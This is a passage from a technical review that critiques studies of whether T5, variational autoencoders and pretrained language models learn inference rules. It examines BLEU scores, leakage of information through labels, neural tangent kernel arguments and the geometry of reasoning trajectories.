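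Some of the operations are not valid rules. One type, generalisation, goes from "rock is a hard material" and "granite is a hard material" to "granite is a kind of rock". That conclusion is true, but the same operation applied to "steel is a hard material" would give the false conclusion that steel is a kind of rock. An inference type in this catalogue describes how a conclusion is built from its premises, so a network could master the type and still reason badly.

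The ten named types cover 84% of the steps. Frame substitution, which replaces a predicate along with its arguments, accounts for 20%, argument substitution for 19%, argument insertion for 18% and generalisation for only 1%.

### The effect of a label on T5

The main experiments used T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. The researchers trained it further to write the conclusion from the two premises, either without a label or with the words "the inference type is" followed by the name of the type. They placed this label before the premises in the encoder's input, before the conclusion in the decoder's text, or after the conclusion.

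They scored the outputs mainly with BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences an output shares with the reference conclusion. The table gives these scores for T5 and for two models that compress the premises into a single vector, a modified T5 with a "bottleneck" and Optimus:

| Model | No label | Encoder, before premises | Decoder, before conclusion | Decoder, after conclusion |
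|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| T5-base | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| T5-large | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| T5-3B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| T5 bottleneck | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Optimus | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Adding a label to the encoder's input raised every model's score, by between 0.02 and 0.11. Each setting has only one score, with no measure of variation between training runs, so T5-3B's gain of 0.02 may be due to chance, though the larger gains are less likely to be.

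However, BLEU measures overlap in wording rather than correct reasoning. Suppose the reference is "a blacktop has a smooth surface" and the model writes "a blacktop has a rough surface". Five of its six words match, as do three of its five pairs of adjacent words and two of its four three-word sequences. A simplified BLEU that averages these shares gives 0.64 to a conclusion that contradicts the right one. "Asphalt makes blacktops smooth" gets 0.08 because only "smooth" matches.

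The labels contain information about the correct conclusion. The annotation procedure begins by finding the premise most similar to that conclusion. If the two differ by one word, the step counts as a substitution, and the kind of substitution depends on whether that word is a verb. The label "example" requires the word "example" in the conclusion. A model given such a label therefore has information about the sentence it has to match, which would raise its BLEU score even if its ability to reason stayed the same.

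The shares of the types limit how much information a label can carry on average. If the unnamed 16% count as one class, the labels have an entropy of about 2.8 bits, equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely options. The premises already provide some of this information, since a premise with "if" makes a conditional inference likely. The rest indicates which of several possible conclusions the dataset's authors chose. For example, "two processes involve energy" would also follow from the two premises about photosynthesis and respiration, but the label "conjunction" points to the long sentence with "and".

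A fair test would replace the correct label with one that a separate classifier predicts from the premises alone, so that any remaining gain could not come from knowledge of the conclusion. Another control would supply an equally informative hint unrelated to inference, such as the conclusion's length or first word.

Results from general-purpose models also fit the idea that the label works as a hint. Without training on the inference types, GPT-4 scored 0.47 when its prompt omitted the type and 0.52 when the prompt named and described it. Llama 3 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.51. Zhang takes the improvement as evidence that the types generalise across models. It does show that very different models can follow the descriptions, but they could also follow an instruction to join two premises with "and".

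The choice of examples can affect scores as much as the labels do. When the researchers removed argument insertion from the dataset, T5-base's score rose from 0.57 to 0.63 without any labels, which is more than the labels achieved. Small differences in average BLEU may therefore reflect which inference types a test contains.

The thesis also reports a check that depends less on wording, in which ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged whether T5-large's conclusions agreed with the premises. When the label was in the encoder's input, the agreement score rose from 0.84 to 0.91 with ChatGPT-4o as judge and from 0.82 to 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the labels did more than improve the match in wording. But the judges looked for contradictions, so a conclusion could score well without following from the premises, or by merely repeating one of them.

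### Does the inference happen in the encoder?

The inference-types work concludes from the advantage of the encoder placement that the model carries out the inference in its encoder. Zhang repeats this in the thesis as the proposition that the inference behaviour "is instantiated at the encoder", but the comparison can't establish it.

T5's decoder can attend to the encoder's vectors for all the input tokens, including the label's, each time it writes a word. The encoder might pass on "argument substitution", "milk is a kind of liquid" and "liquids can flow" with little change, and the decoder would then replace "liquids" with "milk". Alternatively, the encoder might work out "milk can flow", and the decoder would only write it down. A label in the encoder's input would help in both cases.

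Placing the label after the conclusion makes a poor comparison. The decoder generates text from left to right, so the label can't guide a conclusion that comes before it. The label can only have an effect through training, where the model learns to classify a conclusion it has already generated. A low score with this placement would therefore be unsurprising regardless of where the inference took place.

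Training loss is misleading here as well. With the label after the conclusion, T5-base's loss fell from 0.61 to 0.49 even though its BLEU score fell from 0.57 to 0.46. The researchers took lower loss as a sign that labels help training, but the target text now included the fixed words "the inference type is", which are easy to learn. If a conclusion of eight tokens has an average loss of 0.61 and five tokens with almost no loss follow it, the average falls to about 0.38 with no improvement in the conclusion.

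Placing the label before the conclusion is a better comparison, because the decoder can then use it. T5 still did better with the label in the encoder, by 0.03 to 0.08, possibly because its original training gave it more practice with instructions in the encoder's input. Optimus did better with the label before the conclusion (0.25) than in the encoder (0.09). If the better position showed where a model does its inference, Optimus would do its inference in the decoder. A simpler explanation is that its single vector loses much of what the encoder receives, including the label.

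The thesis also argues that inference happens in the encoder using a version of T5 that replaces each token's vector with an entry from a learned list of 10,000. Zhang gave it the premises "a human is a kind of object" and "a child is a kind of young human" and varied only the vector for "object". The conclusions changed in more than that word, for instance to "a boy is a kind of young object", and Zhang infers that the encoder does all the inference. But a decoder that combined the premises itself could also make errors if one of them were altered.

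In a related test, Zhang replaced the vector for "fish" in "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal" with the one for "shark" from "a shark is a kind of fish", and the decoder produced "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". This shows that the vector space allows such an edit and that the decoder can put the result into words. But Zhang made the substitution, so the model did not have to select what to replace.

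It would be more informative to read out the conclusion before the decoder starts. Suppose a simple probe could recover "milk" and "flow" as a pair from the trained encoder's vectors, and could do the same with new words, but could not recover the pairs from the same premises in an untrained encoder. The trained encoder would then probably have combined the words. Researchers could also block the decoder's access to the label's positions. If the label still determined the conclusion, it must have influenced the premises' vectors.

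### Changing the label on the same premises

The earlier blacktop example holds the premises fixed and varies only the label, so it comes closer to the difference between content and rule. From "blacktop is made of asphalt concrete" and "asphalt has a smooth surface", T5-base produced six conclusions in all:

| Label | Conclusion | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Property inheritance | blacktop has a smooth surface | Reasonable |
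| Argument substitution | the blacktop is made of smooth surface | Nonsense |
| Generalisation | a blacktop is a kind of asphalt | Does not follow |
| Argument insertion | asphalt concrete blacktop has a smooth surface | Reasonable |
| Conjunction | asphalt and blacktop have the same surface | Does not follow |
| If-then | if the asphalt has a smooth surface then the blacktop will have a smooth surface | Reasonable |

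Since the premises are identical, the label must cause the differences. It changes the form of the sentence in roughly the intended way, even where the result is absurd. This is some evidence that the model learned to link labels to kinds of operation. But the model could also produce these results if it had learned a typical sentence pattern for each label, such as "X and Y have the same Z" for conjunctions, and filled it with words from the premises.

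Other examples make the pattern-filling explanation more plausible. Given "a pumpkin contains seeds" and "fruit contains seeds", T5 produced "a pumpkin is a kind of fruit" with the label "generalisation" and "fruit is a kind of pumpkin" with the label "frame substitution". With the label "example", it produced "fruit is an example of pumpkins being sown", which contains the required word but has hardly any meaning.

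The bottleneck model sometimes relied on content. In one case, the premises were "sunlight is a kind of solar energy" and "water and sunlight are resources for plants". Under argument substitution, the ordinary T5 replaced "sunlight" correctly and concluded that water and solar energy are resources for plants. The bottleneck model wrote "plants use water and sunlight to produce energy", which is a familiar statement about plants but not the result of the substitution. This example doesn't fit Zhang's description of control by labels as independent of what the premises mean.

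The original work had only hand-picked examples, partly because some premises allow only one conclusion, which leaves nothing correct for the model to write under the other labels. In those cases the model can't both obey the label and reason soundly, and a single score for "control" would mix the two. The thesis adds an automated test in which T5-base writes conclusions for the same premises under various labels and language models judge them, partly by whether they contradict the premises. To distinguish an operation from a sentence pattern, such a test would also need invented words and premises that support several conclusions.

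### From the latent space to the weights

The 2024 version of the inference-types work placed the rule in the latent space. Zhang instead distinguishes a "rule space" (the model's weights) from a "feature space" (its output embeddings), and proposes that inference types are encoded and separated in the rule space. The scores for T5-small, T5-base and T5-large are the same in both versions, so these experiments did not require the change, which mostly reflects a new theoretical argument about how training changes the weights.

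The argument treats the model as a function of the premises and the label. For each label, the dot products of the output gradients for pairs of premises give a separate kernel, or measure of similarity. Zhang infers that each inference type has its own subspace, but different kernels can describe the same set of functions. For a single number x, for example, the kernels x·x′ and 2x·x′ both describe straight lines through the origin. Measurements are therefore needed to show whether the types separate. In the thesis, Zhang claims only that gradients for different types "will tend to point in different directions".

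Gradients seem to separate more clearly when the model receives the labels, but the sentence vectors appear to cluster only partly by type, even when a classifier is trained together with the encoder to tell the types apart. If so, neither result is much evidence for or against a rule in the weights. The four-weight model described earlier can't carry out any inference, yet its gradients are also more similar for examples that share a label.

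Partial clustering could also have several explanations. The content of the premises may dominate the distances, as topic did in the clusters of single sentences. The types also overlap, since the thesis defines property inheritance as a special case of argument substitution. Because the joint classifier trains the encoder to make types readable, even complete clusters would have resulted partly from that training.

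Researchers could test whether the presence of labels causes the separation by assigning each step one of ten meaningless names, at the same frequencies as the real types, and training the same model again. If the gradients separated equally well by these names, that would show that the separation came from having labels in the input. If they separated better by the real types, with topics and wording balanced across types, the operations would be the more likely cause.

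## Theory and experiments on autoencoders trained to separate rules

Even when a label in the input specifies which rule to use, a model's representations may still mix the rules together. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this in autoencoders by training a classifier to predict the rule from the latent vector. They also proposed a theory of why such training should put the rules into the encoder's weights. The final version of the paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, and its three results tables are the same as in the first preprint.

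### The neural tangent kernel

The theory builds on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. For inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the gradients of the output f:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

If the output for x′ is too high by e, a small training step of size ε on x′ changes the output for x by about −ε K(x, x′) e, where K is the kernel. The kernel is 5 for the two examples that illustrated gradient similarity earlier.

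If the kernel stays constant throughout training, it determines how every output develops from its starting value. The kernel is constant for a single linear unit because the gradient is the input, which training doesn't change. But it changes in a network that multiplies x by a weight a and then by a weight b. The output is abx and its gradient is (bx, ax), so for x = 1 the kernel of the input with itself is a² + b². If both weights start at 1 and the correct output is 4, training raises both weights to 2 and the kernel from 2 to 8.

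Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that such changes disappear as the layers of a fully connected network with random initial weights become infinitely wide. The kernel approaches a fixed one that training does not alter and that depends only on the number of layers, the function each unit applies and the spread of the initial weights. With squared error as the loss, the error then splits into components that shrink independently, each by a factor of e^(−λt) after training time t, where λ is the component's strength in the kernel. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), kernel methods also approximate training well for finite networks that are wide enough.

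### From kernels to separate rules

Zhang and colleagues apply this theory to rules as follows:

1. Every training example includes the name of its rule, so the encoder learns a function of the rule, the premises and the conclusion.
2. For each rule, the pairs of examples under that rule define a kernel.
3. Each kernel determines a space of functions, so the solutions for each rule lie in a space of their own.
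4. Different operations call for different weight changes. Under ideal training, the gradients for different rules are at right angles, and training on one rule leaves the others alone.
5. Each rule therefore occupies its own region in the encoder's weights, and its examples form their own cluster in the latent space.

We can check these steps with a model that has one weight per rule. It takes a number x and a rule label, and outputs w₁x for substitution and w₂x for conjunction. The gradients are (x, 0) for substitution and (0, x) for conjunction, so their dot product across rules is always 0. Training on substitutions changes only w₁, so it has no effect on conjunctions. The inference in step 4 from right angles to a lack of interference is therefore correct.

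However, both rules have the same kernel, xx′, and therefore the same space of functions. Right angles between the gradients of different rules thus don't make the rules' function spaces disjoint, as Zhang and colleagues infer that they approximately do. (Two such spaces can never be strictly disjoint, because both contain the function that is 0 everywhere.)

The model is also a counterexample to the inference from weights to clusters. If w₁ and w₂ are both 1, any x gives the same output under either rule, so the outputs overlap completely even though the gradients are perfectly separate.

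Outputs can also separate by rule when gradients do not. Suppose the output is wx for substitution and wx + 100 for conjunction, where the 100 is fixed and x lies between 1 and 2. The outputs form two distant clusters, but the gradient with respect to w is x under both rules, so any two examples have a gradient similarity of 1.

These examples are possible because the proposition doesn't match its test. Zhang and colleagues state it for subspaces of the encoder's representation space, which has 32 dimensions in their experiments, but they test it with gradients, which are directions in the far larger space of weights. Their condition that no two subspaces overlap is also easy to meet. Two planes chosen at random in four dimensions almost always meet only at the origin, whether or not the vectors in them form clusters.

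The step from gradients to clusters is better supported for ordinary classifiers. In *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023) assumed that a network's kernel develops blocks during training, with larger values between examples of the same class than between examples of different classes. From this they proved that, in networks trained with squared error, the last-layer vectors take on a regular structure organised by class. Their experiments on three architectures and three datasets supported the theory.

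Their result assumes the block structure rather than deriving it, and requires more than near-zero values between classes. It also applies to classes in general, not just those that represent rules. If training a network to label cats and dogs produces blocks in the kernel and structure in the vectors, then training one to label substitutions and conjunctions can be expected to do the same, even if the network can't perform either operation.

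Step 4 has a separate problem, because Zhang and colleagues assume much of what they need. They derive near-orthogonal gradients for "idealised training", in which the network has enough capacity and the data for each rule are sufficiently distinct. But a difference in topic between the rules' data can separate the gradients by itself, as in the earlier four-weight model.

Different operations don't have to use different weights either. Dividing e^(−R+c) by c and subtracting c from it both involve copying the expression. A network could use the same weights for copying in both cases and still apply both rules correctly. Its gradients for the two rules would then overlap.

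Unrelated directions also often have near-zero similarity. In a space of a million weights, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001. Low similarity between rules is therefore informative only if examples of the same rule with different content are clearly more similar to each other.

The experiments conflict with the theorem behind the argument. In the infinitely wide limit, the kernel depends on the architecture and the initial weights, so changing the classifier's importance in training could not change it. Yet Zhang and colleagues report different gradient similarities for encoders trained with strong and weak classifiers. If these are gradients of the output, as in their formulas, training changed the kernel and the fixed-kernel theory does not describe the encoders. If they are gradients of the loss, they also depend on the errors, so the similarities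 are not values of the kernel.

Zhang acknowledges in the thesis that assuming infinite width may limit the framework's reliability. The thesis and the first preprint contain a formula for the model's prediction at time t, but its right-hand side does not include t and gives only an end state. The AAAI version omits the formula.

### The autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder turns a sentence into one vector, while a variational autoencoder turns it into a probability distribution over vectors, with a mean and a spread for each number, and draws a vector from it. Zhang and colleagues used vectors of 32 numbers and two encoders, both based on BERT. The posterior encoder receives a rule, premises and a conclusion, and the prior encoder receives only the rule and the premises.

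For each training problem, BM25, a search method that ranks texts by shared words, finds 12 examples with similar wording and the same rule. The posterior encoder turns each example into a vector, and the average of the 12 vectors goes to the decoder, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which writes the conclusion. The prior encoder turns the problem itself into a latent vector, and a linear classifier predicts the rule from that vector. In the paper's diagram, the prior encoder supplies the decoder's vector at test time.

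The training loss has three parts:

loss = reconstruction loss + β × max(τ, KL) + w × classifier loss.

The printed formula has inconsistent signs, since it adds the classifier loss to two terms that training should increase. The reconstruction loss is high if the decoder gives the correct text a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior encoder's distribution is from the prior encoder's. If the two distributions are over a single number, with means 3 and 1 and a spread of 1 each, KL is (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. Once KL falls below the threshold τ, training no longer pushes it lower, and β rises from 0 to 1 in cycles. Both the threshold and the cycling are meant to keep the latent vector informative.

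The classifier weight w determines how strongly training favours vectors from which the rule can be identified. The prior encoder already receives the rule's name as input, so it can make the rule identifiable by copying the name into its vector. The KL term then pulls the posterior encoder's vectors towards the same arrangement. This training should therefore produce clusters by rule even if the model has not learned how to apply the rules.

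Averaging the vectors of the 12 examples may sharpen the clusters further. If the examples had unrelated content, averaging would cut the variance due to content to a twelfth and preserve anything specific to their shared rule. The reduction is probably smaller here because BM25 selects examples with similar wording, and it affects the plots only if they show averaged vectors.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of feeding the latent vector z into the decoder through attention. Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of dimensions. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

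| Where z goes | Formula | Effect of z, as the formula stands |
|---|---|---|
| Added to keys and values | softmax(Q(K + z)ᵀ/√d)(V + z) | Adds z to every output of attention |
| Extra key and value | softmax(Q[z; K]ᵀ/√d)[z; V] | Gives the decoder one more item to attend to |
| Added to queries | softmax((Q + z)Kᵀ/√d)V | Changes which items the decoder attends to |

Adding z to every key shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so the softmax weights don't change. For example, without the division by √d, the query (1, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) give scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding z = (1, 3) to both keys changes the scores to 2 and 1, and the weights stay the same. Adding z to the query instead gives scores of 2 and 3, which reverses the weights.

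With query injection, the vector changes which values the decoder attends to, and those values come from the decoder's text. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that it helps the decoder retrieve stored values. A vector that held only a label for the operation could do this if the decoder had learned what to attend to for each label.

### Three kinds of task

The mathematical data contain 28,000 derivations under seven operations, including division, differentiation and integration. For example, differentiating log(s/W) with respect to s gives 1/s. The roughly 5,000 syllogisms combine four kinds of statement: "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" and "some A are not B". They cover 24 valid patterns. The pattern AA1, for instance, yields "all apples are fruits" from "all apples are edible fruits" and "all edible fruits are fruits". The third task is explanatory inference, such as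 the scar argument, and has about 5,000 examples of ten inference types. An appendix to the first preprint lists 26 syllogism patterns and eight explanatory types, which conflicts with the counts in its main text.

The tasks differ in how much the premises reveal about the rule. In mathematics, several operations can apply to the same expression, and often only the label indicates which one to perform. If the prior encoder's vectors cluster by operation, the information about the operation must come largely from the label.

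A syllogism's pattern is visible in words such as "all", "no" and "some" and in the order of the terms. An encoder could separate the patterns by detecting these features, without drawing any inference from the premises. Running an untrained encoder on the same premises would indicate how much of the separation comes from these features alone.

### Separation and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues plotted the gradient similarities between rules in the last layer of the posterior encoder, with query injection. At a classifier weight of 1.0, most similarities between different rules were close to zero, and at 0.1 more were high. The AAAI paper shows this for mathematics and explanatory inference, and the first preprint also shows it for syllogisms. Similarly, principal component plots of the latent vectors showed clusters by rule at a weight of 1.0 but not at 0.1.

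The comparison supports the claim that a stronger classifier causes the encoder to separate the labelled groups more clearly. This finding is useful for arranging a latent space by rule, but whether clearer separation also helps the model reason has to be judged from the conclusions the model draws.

The table gives accuracy for mathematics and syllogisms, and BLEU for explanatory inference.

| Where z goes | Training | Mathematics | Syllogisms | Explanatory (BLEU) |
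|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent vector | Qwen2.5 alone | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Keys and values | No trainable prior | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| | Classifier weight 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| | Classifier weight 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Extra key and value | No trainable prior | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| | Classifier weight 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| | Classifier weight 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
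| Queries | No trainable prior | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| | Classifier weight 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| | Classifier weight 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Query injection scored best on mathematics and syllogisms. It raised the mathematics score from 0.38 to 0.66, and naming the operation does not by itself explain this gain, because the input to Qwen2.5 alone also names it. No setting beat Qwen2.5 alone on explanatory inference.

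In mathematics and syllogisms, accuracy was lower with a classifier weight of 1.0 than with 0.5 for all three ways of feeding in the vector. With query injection, it fell from 0.66 to 0.51 in mathematics and from 0.86 to 0.33 in syllogisms. The highest syllogism accuracy, 0.92, came from the version without a trainable prior. That version presumably had no classifier, because the classifier works on the prior encoder's vector.

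The syllogism accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 problems. With so few problems, the difference between 0.92 and 0.86 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 0.33 could not. Each setting has only one score, so a bad training run could still explain the drop. For the extra key and value at weight 1.0, BLEU on syllogisms was also 0.00, which suggests that the decoder wrote nothing usable. That looks more like a failure of training than a failure to reason.

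A strong classifier may hurt because the more training rewards the 32 numbers for encoding the rule, the less they may encode about the particular problem. The results fit this explanation, but the paper reports too few matching measurements to test it. With query injection, it gives both accuracies and separation plots only for weight 1.0. It gives only accuracies for weight 0.5 and only plots for weight 0.1.

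The choice of examples that supply the latent vector also affected accuracy. In versions without a trainable prior, Zhang and colleagues replaced the examples retrieved by BM25 with random ones from the corpus. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 0.53 to 0.06 when the vector went into the keys and values, from 0.42 to 0.24 with the extra key and value, and from 0.39 to 0.30 with query injection.

The drop might mean that the vector carries information about wording and content as well as the operation, since otherwise any examples of that operation should do about as well. But examples drawn at random from the whole corpus may also use different operations, which could itself explain the drop. With seven equally common operations, about six in seven random examples would use a different one. A better control would draw random examples of the same operation.

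### New variables

In addition to the usual test, Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics on expressions with a different set of variables. Changing letters does not change the operations, so a model with general rules should do about equally well. Accuracy was about 0.02 in every autoencoder setting:

| Query injection | Familiar variables | New variables |
|---|---|---|
| No trainable prior | 0.3885 | 0.0200 |
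| Classifier weight 0.5 | 0.6642 | 0.0185 |
| Classifier weight 1.0 | 0.5057 | 0.0214 |

Nearly all the accuracies in mathematics are multiples of 1/700, so each test set probably has 700 problems. The scores for new variables would then be 14, 13 and 15 correct answers. Qwen2.5 without a latent vector also scored 0.0185, or 13 correct answers. The vector's improvement on familiar variables did not carry over to new ones.

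At weight 1.0, the model failed on new letters despite the clusters. One would expect this if the vectors carried a label for the rule but the model's weights lacked a general mechanism to apply it.

Another explanation is that the decoder learned the operations but mishandled unfamiliar letters. It might differentiate log(q/Z) correctly but write the more familiar 1/s instead of 1/q. That answer would count as wrong even though the operation was right. BLEU with query injection at weight 0.5 fell from 0.81 to 0.14, but a few wrong letters can lower BLEU a lot in a short expression. Researchers could check whether renaming the letters in an output makes it correct, or train on many more letters and hold some out, to tell the two explanations apart.

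If the operations are intact, the weights encode more of the rule than the accuracy suggests. Even then, the autoencoder would not have fully learned the rule, because a rule for differentiation has to preserve any letters it receives.

### Memorised patterns and rules

When the clusters disappeared at the lower classifier weight, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the network memorised combinations of words instead of learning rules. The plots do not support this conclusion. A network can apply a rule without grouping its vectors by rule, as the adding unit does, and principal component plots can fail to show a distinction that a linear probe would find. At weight 0.1, the classifier might still predict the rule accurately from a direction in which the vectors vary little.

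Evidence of memorisation would have to come from the model's behaviour. A model that had memorised combinations should do well on problems that resemble its training examples and badly on others. The results on familiar and new variables at weights 0.5 and 1.0 fit this pattern, and the clusters are clearest at 1.0. Clusters therefore do not distinguish models that generalise from those that memorise, at least in these experiments, since no model generalised to new letters.

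The first preprint defines a rule as a memorised input-output pattern, which further complicates the contrast. Zhang and colleagues write in its limitations section that they focus mainly on memorisation. By their definition, a table of all 28,000 mathematical derivations, sorted under seven headings, would encode seven rules. Looking up answers in that table would solve every problem it contains but no problem with new letters.

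The AAAI version drops the word "memorised" and describes a rule as an input-output pattern that reflects a specific transformation of inference behaviour. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a rule, because a transformation can apply to new inputs. But the experiments are the same, and Zhang and colleagues still exclude generalisation from the study's aims, even though the abstract presents rule-based generalisation as the alternative to memorisation.

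Under the preprint's definition, the experiments may well achieve their aim. The encoder stores input-output patterns and arranges them by operation, which could make a latent space easier to inspect or control. But the absence of clusters cannot show that a network memorises instead of learning rules, because rules, so defined, are memorised patterns too. It can only suggest that the network arranges its patterns in some other way, for instance by wording.

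Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment with Qwen2.5 alone, whose accuracy in mathematics fell noticeably when training included more than 2,000 examples per operation. They suggest that more examples bring more variety and disrupt the consistency of each operation, and they take the drop as a sign that such models retrieve memorised training examples instead of reasoning by rules. But a model that retrieves examples would have more to retrieve after seeing more of them. The drop could also result from training settings that suited the smaller dataset. Testing each model on both familiar and new variables would help distinguish these explanations, since a shift towards memorisation should widen the gap between the two scores.

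The poor results with examples in the prompt are not evidence either way. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 worked examples along with the problem, its accuracy in mathematics dropped from 0.38 to 0.06. But the model had started writing more examples after its answer, and the researchers included this extra text when they scored the output.

Zhang states more clearly in the corresponding thesis chapter that the framework learns memorised reasoning behaviour and has limited ability to go beyond combinations it has seen. Zhang attributes this to decoders that write one token at a time and proposes trying diffusion models, which can revise a whole text in several steps. The experiments do not isolate the decoder as the cause. The encoders may also produce poor vectors for unfamiliar letters, and the training data may contain too few letters for any architecture to learn that they are interchangeable.

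### Feed-forward layers and attention

Zhang and colleagues also report that feed-forward layers preserve the separation of rules better than attention layers do. They measured this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a decoder-only model, after training it on 4,000 examples per operation. The finding therefore doesn't concern the encoders, where the theory places the rules.

The score they compare is the sum, across layers, of the average similarity between gradients for the same rule. (The caption instead refers to the last layer.) Feed-forward layers scored higher. But separation depends on how this similarity compares with the similarity between different rules, which the score leaves out. Two invented components illustrate the problem:

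| Component | Same rule | Different rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Component A has higher same-rule similarity than B, but B separates the rules much better. In A, nearly all gradients point in similar directions regardless of the rule.

Feed-forward layers could score higher for this reason. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix combines the matrix's input vector with an error signal from the output. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between their input vectors times the cosine between their error signals. Suppose the input vectors for two examples are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the 3 is a component that all inputs share. Their cosine is 9/10, but it would be 0 without the shared component. A layer whose inputs share a large component will therefore tend to have similar gradients for all examples,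 even those with different rules.

Zhang draws a similar conclusion from the T5 experiments. Same-type similarities in T5-small were higher when the encoder's input included the inference type, and Zhang takes this to mean better separation. Whether separation improved again depends on how the similarities between different types changed. As in the four-weight model, a label in the input can also raise the same-type values directly.

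To compare feed-forward and attention layers fairly, researchers would use the same mathematical expressions for every operation and, in each layer, subtract the average gradient similarity between different rules from the average within the same rule. If the difference were still larger in feed-forward layers, their gradients would distinguish the operations more clearly. Disabling parts of each kind of layer would then test more directly which ones the model needs to carry out an operation.

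## Observations of logical structure in pretrained language models

The models in the last two sections received the name of the rule in their input, so some of the structure in their vectors came from the researchers. An ordinary pretrained language model isn't given these names, so if its vectors still reflect the logic of an argument, that structure must come from its input text or its training. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou et al., October 2025) looks for this kind of structure.

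### Eighty versions of each argument

GPT-5 wrote the texts in two stages. It first produced 30 logical structures in symbols, each with 8 to 16 steps. It then rewrote each structure for 20 topics, such as weather and education, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, under instructions not to merge, split or reorder steps. This gives 80 versions of each structure, or 2,400 texts in total. Zhou and colleagues report 2,430, and the other 30 may be the symbolic originals.

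One structure has nine steps. In the weather version, the first three are the rules that moisture over the city brings thunderclouds, that thunderclouds bring heavy rain, and that a cold front lowers the temperature wherever it passes. The next two are the facts that a cold front is passing the airport and that there is moisture over the city. The last four are the conclusions that thunderclouds develop, that heavy rain occurs, that the temperature drops at the airport, and that both the rain and the temperature drop occur. In the finance version, a firm's high interest coverage replaces the moisture, and a new bank loan replaces the rain.

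The models read these arguments without writing any of the steps. Zhou and colleagues compared the paths of averaged step vectors by position, velocity and curvature, as described earlier. The table gives the average similarity for pairs of texts with the same logic, topic or language. In the shuffled version, Qwen3 0.6B read the steps in random order.

| Measure | Model | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
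|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| | LLaMA3 8B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B, shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | LLaMA3 8B | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| | LLaMA3 8B | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

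Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vectors' positions depend on content, while how they change depends on logic. Shared logic has the least effect on similarity in position and the most on similarity in velocity and curvature. Shuffling the steps barely changes the similarity in position but nearly eliminates the similarity in velocity and curvature.

The paper also offers a theory meant to establish that logical statements control velocity. The theory assumes that the vectors lie on a smooth curve, so the change from one step to the next is the integral of the velocity along that curve. This is true of any smooth curve, including one through vectors for text with no logical structure, so the claim about logic depends on the measurements.

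### What the averages contain

The position figures mostly reflect language. Each text has 79 others with the same logic and 119 on the same topic, and 24% of each group (19 and 29 texts) are in the same language as the text. Texts in the same language have an average similarity of 0.85, so they alone should contribute about 0.24 × 0.85 = 0.20 to both averages. That is most of the 0.26 for logic and of the 0.30 for topic, which differ by only 0.04.

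Language has less effect on velocity, where texts in the same language have an average similarity of only 0.08. But the average for texts with the same logic includes pairs that also share a topic or a language. Of the 79 texts with the same logic as a given text, three are translations of it, and 19 are in the same language and can share words such as "if" and "then". If these 22 had a velocity similarity of 0.5 and the other 57 only 0.04, the average would still be 0.17. The paper's heatmaps show texts with the same logic aligning across topics and languages, but they cover only part of the dataset. An average for pairs that differ in both topic and language would be better evidence.

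A velocity similarity of 0.17 is also small. Suppose each velocity is the sum of a part that all versions of an argument share and an unrelated part at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between two versions' velocities is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length, so the versions would have 17% in common. Still, 0.17 is too high to be due to chance in a space of about a thousand dimensions, like that of Qwen3 0.6B. Logic has the largest effect of the three factors on velocity, but most of the velocity remains unexplained.

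Very few steps could also account for most of the average. A nine-step argument has eight changes, and if one had a cosine of 1 and the others 0.05, the average would be 0.17. In the weather example, four of the eight changes are between premises, where the model is processing new information and has nothing to infer yet. Separate averages for premises and conclusions would show whether the similarity is related to inference.

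The 80 versions share a whole argument structure, which usually combines several inference rules. The conclusions about thunderclouds and rain both use modus ponens, which derives B from "if A then B" and A. If modus ponens had a characteristic velocity, these two steps should have similar velocities, and so should uses of the rule in other argument structures. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and they explicitly disclaim a mapping from individual rules to geometric operations. Their results could support the claim that a model's vectors reflect an argument's overall structure, which is weaker than the claim that the vectors encode its rules.

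### Wording that goes with the logic

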